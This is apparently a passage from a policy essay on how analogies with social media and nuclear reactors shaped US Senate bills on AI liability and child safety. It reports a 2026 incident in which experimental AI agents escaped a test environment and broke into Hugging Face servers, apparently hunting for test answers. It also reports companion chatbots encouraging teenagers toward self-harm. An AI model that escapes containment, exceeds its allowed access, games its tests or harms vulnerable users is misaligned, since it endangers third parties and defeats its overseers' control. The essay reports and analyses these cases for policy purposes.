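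Courts applied the law broadly and dismissed many suits before plaintiffs could see a company's internal documents. Changing the rules later proved difficult. In 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care that their design does not harm children, but the House never voted on it. A Senate committee approved a new version on 5 August 2026, as Hagen reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). By then the House had passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

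But some lawsuits succeeded without any change to Section 230. In 2026 plaintiffs won verdicts against social media companies in Los Angeles and New Mexico. At a Senate hearing that Tech Policy Press transcribed, the chair said the verdicts proved that companies had designed their platforms to addict children. Section 230 is a weaker defence against a claim about a company's own design, such as an endless feed, than against a claim about a user's post. The senators' history therefore needs qualifying, because Section 230 delayed these cases for many years but did not rule them out.

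### A bill to deny AI companies immunity

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act on 14 June 2023, four weeks after the hearing with Altman. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023), would waive immunity for claims and criminal charges related to generative AI. Blumenthal said AI companies should take responsibility for their business decisions "without any Section 230 legal shield", according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*.

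The bill never got a recorded vote. On 13 December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected (Washington Examiner, *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz*, 2023). Hawley had again argued from the example of social media, describing Section 230 as a government subsidy that the big platforms had abused (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, 2023).

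Opponents ranged from the American Civil Liberties Union to the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute. Their joint letter, which appears in Techdirt's *Josh Hawley Back To Try To Hotline His Awful AI/Section 230 Bill*, said the bill was "far from targeting any clear problem" and would threaten free expression. Their criticism of its breadth was fair. According to Tech Policy Press, the bill removed protection whenever the conduct behind a claim involved the use or provision of generative AI. A social network that offered its users an AI writing tool might have become liable for what they posted with it.

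The larger problem is that Section 230 may not have protected AI companies in the first place. It covers information from "another" provider, and it defines a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. In May, Marcus had distinguished reproducing content from generating it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court argument in February 2023 that the law would not protect AI-generated text.

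Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a local dentist. If the chatbot quotes an online review that calls the dentist a fraud, its developer can argue that the reviewer provided the information. If the chatbot invents the accusation, the developer can't attribute it to another provider. If the chatbot turns three mildly critical reviews into an accusation of fraud, a court would have to decide whether the developer had helped create that accusation. The R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* assumes that developers already have Section 230 protection and warns that losing it could stop "the next digital revolution before it starts".

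AI companies have not relied much on this argument in the best-known cases. In May 2025 a Georgia judge rejected a libel claim by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The judge ruled on ordinary libel grounds, including that the journalist who saw the accusation had not believed it. When a bereaved mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, the company mainly cited freedom of speech. The 2023 bill would have settled a real uncertainty without giving anyone a new ground for suing. A plaintiff would still have had to show negligence, a defective product or some other legal wrong.

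### The parents' hearing

Megan Garcia, the mother who had sued Character.AI, testified on 16 September 2025 before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) lists four other witnesses: a Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe; Matthew Raine, a father from California; Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group; and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association.

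Garcia's son Sewell died by suicide at 14 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a romantic partner. She said it never told him that it was not human or that he should talk to a person. She had not been allowed to read his last messages because the company claimed they were trade secrets. Raine's son Adam died at 16. He had started using ChatGPT for homework, and his father said it mentioned suicide to him 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did.

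Doe had used screen limits and parental controls, and her son had no social media accounts. She said that Character.AI's chatbots, in an app rated for ages 12 and over, encouraged him to injure himself and turned him against his family. When she sued, Character.AI argued that her son had agreed at 15 to a contract that required private arbitration and capped the company's liability at $100.

These witnesses testified under oath, as is the Judiciary Committee's practice, but nobody presented the companies' side. Hawley said he had invited Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and other executives, and none came. In its later answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and said ChatGPT had directed him to get help more than 100 times. Senator Klobuchar had noted at the hearing that the chatbot referred him to a suicide hotline and then continued the conversation.

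Social media gave the senators a reason to act quickly. Prinstein, who had warned the committee about it in 2023, said that "we did not act decisively on social media as it emerged" and that children were suffering as a result. The proposed remedies mostly came from other comparisons. Blumenthal called AI a product "like a toaster or an automobile", and said that telling parents to supervise their children better was like blaming a driver for defective brakes. That comparison supports suing the manufacturer. Marsha Blackburn listed things that the law already keeps from children, such as alcohol, tobacco and strip clubs, which supports an age limit. Durbin recalled his long campaign against tobacco companies and said that making AI companies pay would change their behaviour.

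The table compares what the witnesses requested with two bills that followed within weeks.

| Request | Witnesses | Bill that took it up |
|---|---|---|
| Legal liability, with access to the courts | Doe, Torney, Prinstein | AI LEAD Act |
| No AI companions for minors, with age checks | Garcia, Torney | GUARD Act |
| A duty to disclose that a chatbot is not human or a licensed therapist | Prinstein | GUARD Act |
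| Safety testing before release | Doe, Garcia, Torney | Neither |
| A ban on selling children's data | Prinstein | Neither |

Durbin announced the AI LEAD Act in his opening statement, before any of the parents had spoken, so the hearing can't fully explain the bills.

### Chatbots as defective products

Durbin and Hawley introduced the bill on 29 September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would treat every AI system as a product and create a federal right to sue over the harm it causes. Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could all bring cases. A developer would be liable if a claimant proved one of four things:

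- it did not take reasonable care in designing the system
- it did not take reasonable care to give adequate warnings
- the system did not live up to a specific promise
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it

The fourth ground is strict liability, under which a developer would have to pay even if it had taken all possible care. A claimant who alleges careless design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the danger. Raine gave an example of such evidence when he told senators that ChatGPT shut down some politically sensitive conversations, so OpenAI could have made it do the same with conversations about suicide.

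Other provisions closely match the parents' complaints. The bill would void contract terms that waive a user's rights, dictate where a claim is heard or unreasonably limit liability, so Character.AI could not have relied on its $100 cap. Courts would presume that a danger is not obvious to anyone under 18. The strict liability rule covers foreseeable misuse, which would weaken the argument that a teenager broke the terms of service. States could pass stronger protections. The bill doesn't mention Section 230, so a company could still try to use it as a defense.

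Blumenthal said companies had defended themselves against the families by arguing that a chatbot is a service, a defence that classing AI as a product answers. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, partly rejected that defence under existing law and let most of Garcia's case proceed. She treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will rule on either point in this case.

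Conway's distinction works well for social media, where engineers design the notifications and other people write the posts. Prinstein made the same distinction at the hearing when he said that the problem was the functions and "not the content". The distinction is much harder to draw for a chatbot, because the developer's training also produces the dangerous sentences. The AI LEAD Act addresses this by counting the choice of training data, fine-tuning and testing as part of a product's design, though a court might still decide that some claims punish speech.

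PolicyRisk's online tracker page, *AI LEAD Act*, lists the bill only as introduced. States have sued OpenAI without waiting for it. Florida sued the company and Altman on 1 June 2026, with claims that include strict liability, negligence and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). By November, at least eight states were suing the company over harm from ChatGPT, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Those cases may let appeal courts decide what Garcia's case left undecided.

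### Rules for companion chatbots

The child protection bill, the GUARD Act, has got further. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, and the Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026, while parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched. According to Hawley's office, in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), the bill would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to say that they are not human or professionally qualified, and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to hurt themselves. Covington, a law firm, notes that the bill applies to companies that act "knowing or recklessly disregarding" certain risks. A company therefore could not escape liability simply by choosing not to find out what its chatbot did.

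Blumenthal again drew on social media in his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*, saying that Congress has learned not to rely on such companies to regulate themselves and that he is "done with 'trust us'".

California had already enacted SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect the following January. Operators of companion chatbots must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. The law lets private parties sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

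On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. The bill called letting children use companion chatbots without adequate protection "a reckless social experiment" (quoted in Kelley Drye, 2025). Newsom thought the bill could amount to a complete ban for minors. His objection also applies to the GUARD Act's outright ban on companions if the act defines them too broadly, and The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that civil liberties groups had criticised the act's language as overly broad.

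Ambrose (2026), who writes for the technology think tank ITIF, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that legislators are "recycling" a social media playbook of age checks and bans that already works badly. Age checks for everyone, for example, would make chatbots collect more personal information. Ambrose proposes instead that parents mark a device as a child's once, so that apps can read the setting. Ambrose also calls for better parental controls and specific duties when a child talks about suicide. Nearly 100 state chatbot bills had appeared by August 2026, so companies may soon face many different versions of these rules.

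The device setting would be less intrusive than checking everyone's identity, but a child could avoid it by borrowing an adult's phone. Doe's testimony also suggests that parents need more than controls. She had limited how long her son used his phone, and the harm came from what the chatbot told him during that time.

### Differences that have faded

Altman's case in May 2023 that ChatGPT was unlike social media rested mainly on its private use and OpenAI's lack of advertising.

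Advertising no longer separates chatbots from social media. In January 2026 OpenAI announced it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans, and it began the next month. It said advertisements would not affect answers or appear near sensitive subjects such as mental health. Even with those limits, OpenAI now has some of a social network's incentive to prolong conversations. Companies that rely on subscriptions also gain when users become attached, and Garcia cited reports that people spent an average of more than two hours a day with Character.AI's chatbots.

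Altman's point about privacy was a good one for election misinformation, which needs an audience. But for a lonely teenager, privacy was part of the danger, because no one else could see the conversation with the chatbot and object. The comparison with social media was therefore less useful for explaining how the harm happens than why a company might allow it.

### A harm without a reader

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 had little in common with social media, since it didn't involve anyone reading harmful messages or being tempted to spend too long online. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models when agents running on them escaped from a supposedly isolated environment. According to Boone, the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity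 failures* (2026) reported that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and gained access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face thought the agents were looking for the answers to their test.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company had found, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

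The state relies on its law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. It wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take away any profits from the alleged violations and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of two defendants. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would come to only $400,000:

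80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A judge might count one violation for each person OpenAI had misled, which could make the fine far larger. If the judge did not, the order to change its practices would matter much more to the company than the fine.

Supporters of product liability can fairly reply that their approach covers agents as well as chatbots. The AI LEAD Act defines an AI system to include software that takes "actions", defines design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", and does not require a claimant to have bought the product. If a customer's agent wrecked a stranger's database, the stranger could sue the agent's developer.

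The Hugging Face case exposes a gap in that reply. Under the AI LEAD Act, courts would judge a design by its condition at the time of "sale or distribution", but OpenAI had neither sold nor distributed these experimental models. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI had "released" the model, whereas California describes agents that should have stayed inside a research environment. Liability could depend on which description a court accepted. Congress could close the gap by extending the rule to internal testing and use.

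The social media comparison probably narrowed the debate about liability. The typical case is a child harmed by something on a screen, and Hawley's subcommittee spent much of the 2025–26 Congress on such harms. Senators still noticed other harms, and Hawley sponsored the AI LEAD Act and a bill to test models for loss of control in the same month. But the committee that heard from the parents approved the GUARD Act unanimously, while the testing bill stayed in a different committee and had no similar group of families to speak for it.

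### The limits of a lawsuit

A claimant usually has to prove that the product more likely than not caused the harm. This is especially difficult when a product makes a common problem somewhat more common. Suppose that 10 in every 100 teenagers become depressed in a given year, but 13 in every 100 who use a chatbot heavily do (both numbers are invented). If the chatbot caused the difference, it accounts for three of the 13 cases, so the chance that it caused any particular one is

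3/13 ≈ 23%

Among a million heavy users, the chatbot would have made 30,000 people depressed, yet none of them could win a lawsuit on these statistics alone. The chatbot would have to more than double the risk of depression before the chance that it caused a given person's depression passed 50%. Chatbot companies keep records of what their chatbots tell users, and these could make an individual case much stronger. Garcia's experience shows that a family may have to fight to see them.

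Lawsuits are also slow. Ten California cities and counties sued lead paint makers under public nuisance law in a case that began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a court may still be considering a model's defects long after its developer has withdrawn it. A judge can sometimes order changes sooner, which is one advantage of California's approach.

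Arbitration keeps some claims from reaching a judge. In November 2026 Hawley and Durbin introduced a bill to stop companies from enforcing advance arbitration agreements when a minor is harmed online. At a hearing on the gaming platform Roblox the next day, the law professor Myriam Gilles called a right to sue that ends in secret arbitration "a right in name only", according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). A state that sues on its own behalf, as California did, has not signed such an agreement.

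The last limit on liability is the company's wealth. Suppose a developer with $50 billion to lose has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected payment is at most one thousandth of $50 billion, or $50 million. The threat of lawsuits would give it no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, even if $500 million would remove the danger. The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested adding punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that companies pay for the risk while they still can. The Hugging Face break-in would be an obvious candidate for such damages, but a court would have to estimate how much worse it might have been.

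### Insurance for reactors

The nuclear industry faced this problem in the 1950s. Insurers would not cover the worst accident a reactor might have, and companies would not build reactors without protection from ruin. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required reactor owners to buy as much private insurance as they could, then about $60 million. The act added $500 million of government coverage and capped liability at the combined total.

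The industry has since taken over most of the cost. Each large plant now carries $500 million of insurance for a reactor site. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 94 reactors, the total is

$500 million + 94 × $166 million ≈ $16 billion

Beyond that, Congress has promised to decide what more to do. Victims of a serious accident also have an easier time in court because the owner must give up some of the usual defences, including the argument that it was not at fault.

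This nuclear insurance scheme is in one way a more useful precedent for AI than the reactor licence, because Congress designed it when insurers had almost no accidents to base prices on, and AI insurers are in a similar position. The shared payments also give reactor owners a reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute that inspects their plants and compares their performance.

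A pool for AI would have far fewer members. If six frontier developers had to provide the same $16 billion, each would owe about $2.7 billion. The largest could raise that much, but a smaller one might not be able to. Reactor owners also rarely compete for the same customers, whereas AI companies do and would be reluctant to let rivals examine their models. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a developer should pay for an accident involving a model that someone else downloaded and ran on their own computer.

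The Fukushima disaster has led to more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, several times the American pool, so the cap could leave taxpayers or victims to bear most of the cost of a similar accident in the United States. An AI company with a cap would also have even less reason to prevent the largest disasters than one that could lose everything. Congress accepted these drawbacks for reactors partly because it also required owners to be licensed and inspected.

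Some senators have considered a similar combination for AI. In September 2026 negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The draft would also override state AI laws, so depending on its wording, families could gain a federal standard of care but lose some of the protection they already have in states such as California.

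## How much the analogies changed policy

Senators who want AI companies to face lawsuits often cite the history of social media, but some of them wanted to expose technology companies to lawsuits before ChatGPT existed. Hawley, for example, introduced a bill in 2019 to limit Section 230. It can be hard to tell from a transcript whether an analogy led a lawmaker to a policy or the lawmaker chose the policy first and then looked for an analogy to make it sound sensible.

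### Reasoning or justification

Most of the debate among political scientists over how much analogies change policy has been about war. *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process* (Taylor and Rourke, 1995) examined how members of Congress decided what to do about Iraq during the Gulf crisis of 1991. Members could cite Vietnam as a warning against war, or the Munich agreement of 1938 as a warning against appeasing an aggressor. Taylor and Rourke concluded that members mostly used these analogies to justify choices that ideology and party had already determined.

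In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) uses President Johnson's 1965 decisions about Vietnam to argue that leaders also use analogies to think. In Khong's framework, an analogy helps a decision-maker define the situation, see what is at stake and find a possible response. It then helps them judge whether that response would succeed, whether it would be morally right and what dangers it would bring.

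Graham's comparison of AI with nuclear reactors performed about half of these tasks. He defined AI as a dangerous technology with peaceful uses, emphasised the stakes by mentioning the bomb, and suggested a licence. He said little about whether a licence would work as well for AI, or what it might cost. A senator could make all the same points purely for effect, so the list of tasks can't by itself show whether a senator is reasoning with an analogy or using it to justify a policy.

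Khong tries to separate them in two ways. One is to look for analogies that officials used repeatedly in private, where they weren't trying to persuade voters. In a meeting with Johnson in July 1965, for instance, the diplomat Henry Cabot Lodge compared staying out of Vietnam to Munich. Khong gathered this kind of evidence from declassified documents and interviews with senior officials. The evidence isn't conclusive, since advisers also try to persuade presidents.

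The other way is to ask whether an analogy explains a detail that other motives don't. A wish to contain communism explains why Johnson would fight in Vietnam, but not why he chose gradual bombing and about 100,000 more troops over a massive air campaign or a call-up of the reserves. In the Korean War, American intervention had saved South Korea, but China entered the war when American forces approached its border. An official with Korea in mind would therefore want to intervene without provoking China. But Johnson also feared that a full mobilisation would endanger his social programmes in Congress, which would also explain his caution.

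Nearly all the evidence about AI analogies is public, which makes Khong's first method almost impossible to use. Hearings are at least partly performances, so staff memos and early drafts of the Blumenthal-Hawley framework would show far better than another transcript whether anyone writing it was thinking of nuclear reactors.

### Experiments with a beast and a virus

Experiments avoid the problem of private motives, because researchers can give similar people different analogies and compare what they choose. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) asked 485 students to read a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. In the beast group, 74% of the proposed solutions emphasised enforcement, such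 as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56% in the virus group. The rest emphasised social reforms, such as better schools.

A second experiment varied only one word, "beast" or "virus", and found a similar gap, 71% against 54%. People seemed not to notice the effect. Only 3% of the students in the original experiment named the metaphor as an influence, and most of the others cited the statistics.

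When the metaphor opened the report, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group chose to investigate the police or prisons further. When the researchers moved it to the last sentence, the difference disappeared. If hearings work the same way, Blumenthal's opening remarks about social media were more likely to affect how senators understood the rest of the morning than Graham's reactor analogy, which came well after Altman had proposed a licence.

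The metaphor's effect also varied by party. Republicans chose the answer that matched it 49% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 63% for Democrats and independents. The paper suggests that this may reflect differences in openness. Whatever the reason, some people's existing views evidently limit how much a metaphor can sway them, and members of Congress have firmer views than most people who fill in online surveys.

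Thibodeau and Boroditsky's follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), offered people a list of remedies and again found an effect. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) retested that version in four experiments. It added a group who read only that crime was a "problem", and some versions of the text that left out other words suggesting illness or attack. None of the four experiments found an effect of the metaphor.

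Their first three experiments, with about 250 people each, could easily have missed a small effect, so they ran a fourth with 1,026. In the fourth, 53% of the beast group ranked an enforcement measure first, against 55% of the virus group and 56% of the group whose text called crime a "problem". In the two experiments that also asked for people's views beforehand, reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word they had seen. Similarly, an hour of testimony about the dangers of AI might make senators want more regulation whether the witness compares AI to reactors, compares it to drugs or uses no analogy.

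Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five remedies, neighbourhood watch programmes, as closer to reform than to enforcement. On a scale from reform (0) to enforcement (100), people rated the programmes at 59 in 2011 and 37 in 2014. Steen and colleagues had counted the programmes as enforcement. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted them as reform, they found an effect in the data from the fourth experiment.

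Results are weak evidence when researchers get them by changing how they count answers after a null result. The reply is more convincing because Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a new experiment, which offered 521 people only two remedies, street patrols and school reform, and reported the effect again. The metaphor probably influences some people. But the effect is small by the usual standards and can disappear when researchers change the list of answers, so it would be rash to assume that a comparison in one hearing changed a bill two years later.

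Historical analogies may be more persuasive than a single word. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) tested them on 4,444 Americans in three experiments about foreign policy. People were 7.4 percentage points more likely to rate a president's decision as the best strategy when the president used an analogy to defend it than when the president did not. Other reasoned justifications worked just as well. The paper also cites a study from Chile in which comparing police brutality to repression under the Pinochet dictatorship increased support for police reform only among people already inclined to favour it.

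These experiments measured how well an analogy builds public support for a policy that a leader has already chosen. The results therefore fit Taylor and Rourke's account at least as well as Khong's. If analogies help win over the public, politicians have a good reason to use them even if they learn nothing from them.

### Research on AI analogies

None of those experiments was about AI or tested legislators. Research on AI metaphors has grown quickly, and the blog Making Science Public (2025) describes dozens of recent papers, including systematic studies of the media, policy and education. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected the public's metaphors for AI to understand how people see it. That is useful background for a legislator, but showing that an analogy changes policy would require giving similar people different analogies and comparing the rules they then support.

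Such an experiment would be hard to run on Congress, which has only 535 voting members. If an analogy raised support for licensing from 50% to 60%, researchers would need about 770 people, split into two equal groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could instead test congressional staff, who write many of the questions and most of the drafts.

Text analysis of hearings would avoid the shortage of people, but counting the word "nuclear" would not be enough. Researchers would have to record who made each comparison, which rule it supported and whether the speaker had already endorsed that rule. Stanford's counts of witnesses at AI hearings include none of this information.

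The reviews of AI analogies mostly catalogue arguments. Hatz divides the 43 works on nuclear history into four problem areas: the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The main finding is that scholars often compare AI to nuclear technology for purposes that don't require a close resemblance.

One purpose of these analogies is to supply concepts. Some researchers have adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any one country from seeking dominance through superintelligence. Another purpose is to warn. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy, and concludes that developers should not put off safety work in the hope of a secret lead over their rivals. The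 third is to make bold options, such as international control, seem worth discussing.

An analogy could influence policy without leaving a trace in a bill's text, for instance by persuading a senator to reject a proposal. Hatz's review included only works that drew lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, nearly all by researchers, so it can't show how often a lawmaker heard the nuclear comparison and ignored it.

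The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, is much broader. It lists 55 analogies, from "black box" to "the new electricity", along with the policy concerns each brings to mind. It also identifies five stages at which metaphors can matter: when people develop a technology, when scholars study its effects, when problems reach the political agenda, when officials compare policies, and when legislatures and courts settle the law.

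Maas's examples from older technologies are more persuasive than the catalogue. The US military treated the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of war alongside land and sea, which supported a larger military role in cybersecurity and the creation of US Cyber Command. Maas also describes "foundational" metaphors, which become so embedded in policy that people may stop noticing them. If those are the influential ones, a search for memorable comparisons in hearings will miss them.

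### Four tests

The public record can still help show whether an analogy influenced a policy or was only rhetorical. An analogy probably had more influence if it came before the proposal, if the resulting policy included a distinctive feature of the source case, if its supporters kept their position when their interests changed, and if other legislatures that heard it reached the same conclusion. The table applies these tests to four well-known cases.

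| Analogy and policy | Came before the proposal? | Distinctive features copied? | Position kept? | Same result elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors, for licensing developers | No, Altman had already proposed it | Few | Not by Altman | No |
| Social media, for lawsuits | Yes for the AI bills, but not for Hawley's dislike of Section 230 | None to copy, since it is a warning | Yes, by Hawley and Blumenthal | Partly |
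| The IPCC, for a UN panel on AI | Yes | Several | No clear change of interests | Yes, at Bletchley |
| The early internet, for a pause on state AI laws | Unclear | One, a temporary bar on state action | No clear change of interests | No, the Senate removed it |

The order of events can rule out influence more easily than it can prove it. Graham can't have given Altman the idea of licensing, although he may have made it easier for other senators to accept. The IPCC comparison was in use long before Coons raised it in Congress in May 2023. France and Canada announced plans for an international panel on AI in December 2018, and President Macron had presented the idea as an IPCC for AI. The analogy clearly came before the UN panel, but Coons had little to do with that.

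The test of distinctive features comes closest to Khong's argument about Johnson's choice of a limited war. A licence requirement could have come from the rules for reactors, restaurants or driving, but a requirement to calculate an accident rate would point to reactors. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework did not require that calculation. The UN panel, by contrast, does share distinctive features with the IPCC, since both assess published research and avoid recommending particular policies.

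Copied flaws are especially good evidence that an analogy shaped a bill, much as an identical wrong answer suggests that one pupil copied from another. The AI LEAD Act may not cover harm during a developer's internal tests, because it judges a design as of its "sale or distribution". That phrase comes from ordinary product liability law, where it suits products like toasters, which can't hurt many people before they leave the factory. The bill's sponsors had no obvious reason to want this gap, so it probably came from treating AI as a product.

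The EU's AI Act has a similar history. Its first draft followed EU product law and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Maas warns that product safety law can miss dangers that arise during development. In both cases, treating AI as a product affected the text's details more clearly than the reactor comparison affected any American bill. Lawyers may hardly have thought of "product" as an analogy, as Maas's account of foundational metaphors would predict.

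The test of changed interests is hard to apply fairly because people also change their minds for good reasons. When Senator Welch repeated Graham's comparison with reactors later in the 2023 hearing, Altman praised it, but two years later he opposed requiring approval. Nothing about reactors had changed, so the comparison can't have been enough to keep him in favor of the policy.

Hawley is a better example of consistency. He kept writing bills to make AI companies liable after a president from his own party took office and opposed most AI regulation. However, he and Blumenthal dropped their licensing proposal, and their 2025 bill required testing instead.

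Legislatures in different countries have also drawn different rules from similar comparisons, and countries seem to choose the kind of enforcement they already use. Two months after Michael Osborne told a House of Commons committee that governments might control AI as they do nuclear weapons, the British government published a plan that relied mainly on existing regulators. At the UN, speakers repeatedly cited the IAEA, but member states created a scientific panel with no inspectors. Legislators also drew different lessons from social media. Many American senators concluded that victims should be able to sue, while Parliament responded to online harms with the Online Safety Act of 2023, which relies mostly on a regulator that can fine companies.

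### Rival explanations

Company interests alone explain many of the witnesses' positions. Montgomery's wrench analogy supports rules on how AI is used, and because IBM sells AI tools to other businesses, those rules would put more of the burden on its customers. Brad Smith's comparison with aircraft certification was unusual because it supported imposing duties on Microsoft, although a large company can meet such duties more easily than a new competitor can.

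Interests explain less about which institution a company chooses. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run similar businesses, but in July 2026 they proposed three different kinds of oversight body, two of them modelled on existing American institutions. The analogies may have affected how the executives thought oversight should work, though they may also have had political reasons that outsiders can't see.

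Party affiliation explains some uses of analogy very well. At the June 2025 hearing on China, Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, used the Manhattan Project to defend clean energy tax credits, and Zach Nunn, a Republican, used it to praise a privately funded data centre plan. Each supported a policy his party already liked, as Taylor and Rourke would expect. Party control also affects which policies survive, as when President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order.

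But the parties don't divide neatly over AI. The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22–0, and the Senate rejected the moratorium 99–1. An analogy may help such coalitions form even if it changes nobody's mind. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends "incompletely theorized agreements" to AI researchers who worry about different dangers, so that they can support the same policy without settling why. The analogy with social media has let senators do the same. Durbin emphasised child exploitation and online drug sales, and Hawley described Section 230 as a subsidy that big platforms had abused. They could write a liability bill together without agreeing on which was the main problem.

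Senators made 11 of the 14 main comparisons at the hearing of 16 May 2023 and witnesses made only three, which weakens the case for witness selection as an explanation. Witnesses contributed more to the details, such as Marcus's plan to release models in stages and Altman's suggestion of a threshold based on computing power. Witness selection also determines who can object. Nobody spoke for the AI companies at the parents' hearing in September 2025, although Hawley said he had invited executives.

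Committee jurisdiction probably explains more. The judiciary committees deal with courts and legal rights, so it is unsurprising that their members often turn to lawsuits. Cruz's Commerce Committee called its May 2025 hearing "Winning the AI Race", and members of the House committee on China compared AI to the space race and the Manhattan Project. Altman asked a judiciary subcommittee for licensing in 2023, then told the Commerce Committee in 2025 that he opposed required approval. The president, the competition from China and the audience had all changed in the meantime, so nobody can say how much each contributed to his reversal.

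A committee's jurisdiction does not determine what its members discuss. The judiciary subcommittee spent much of its first AI hearing on licences and a new agency, which were outside its usual business. Jurisdiction seems to matter more when a bill needs a committee's vote. Hawley and Blumenthal's child protection bill went to the Judiciary Committee, where both sit, and passed unanimously. Their bill to test advanced models went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and was still there nine months later.
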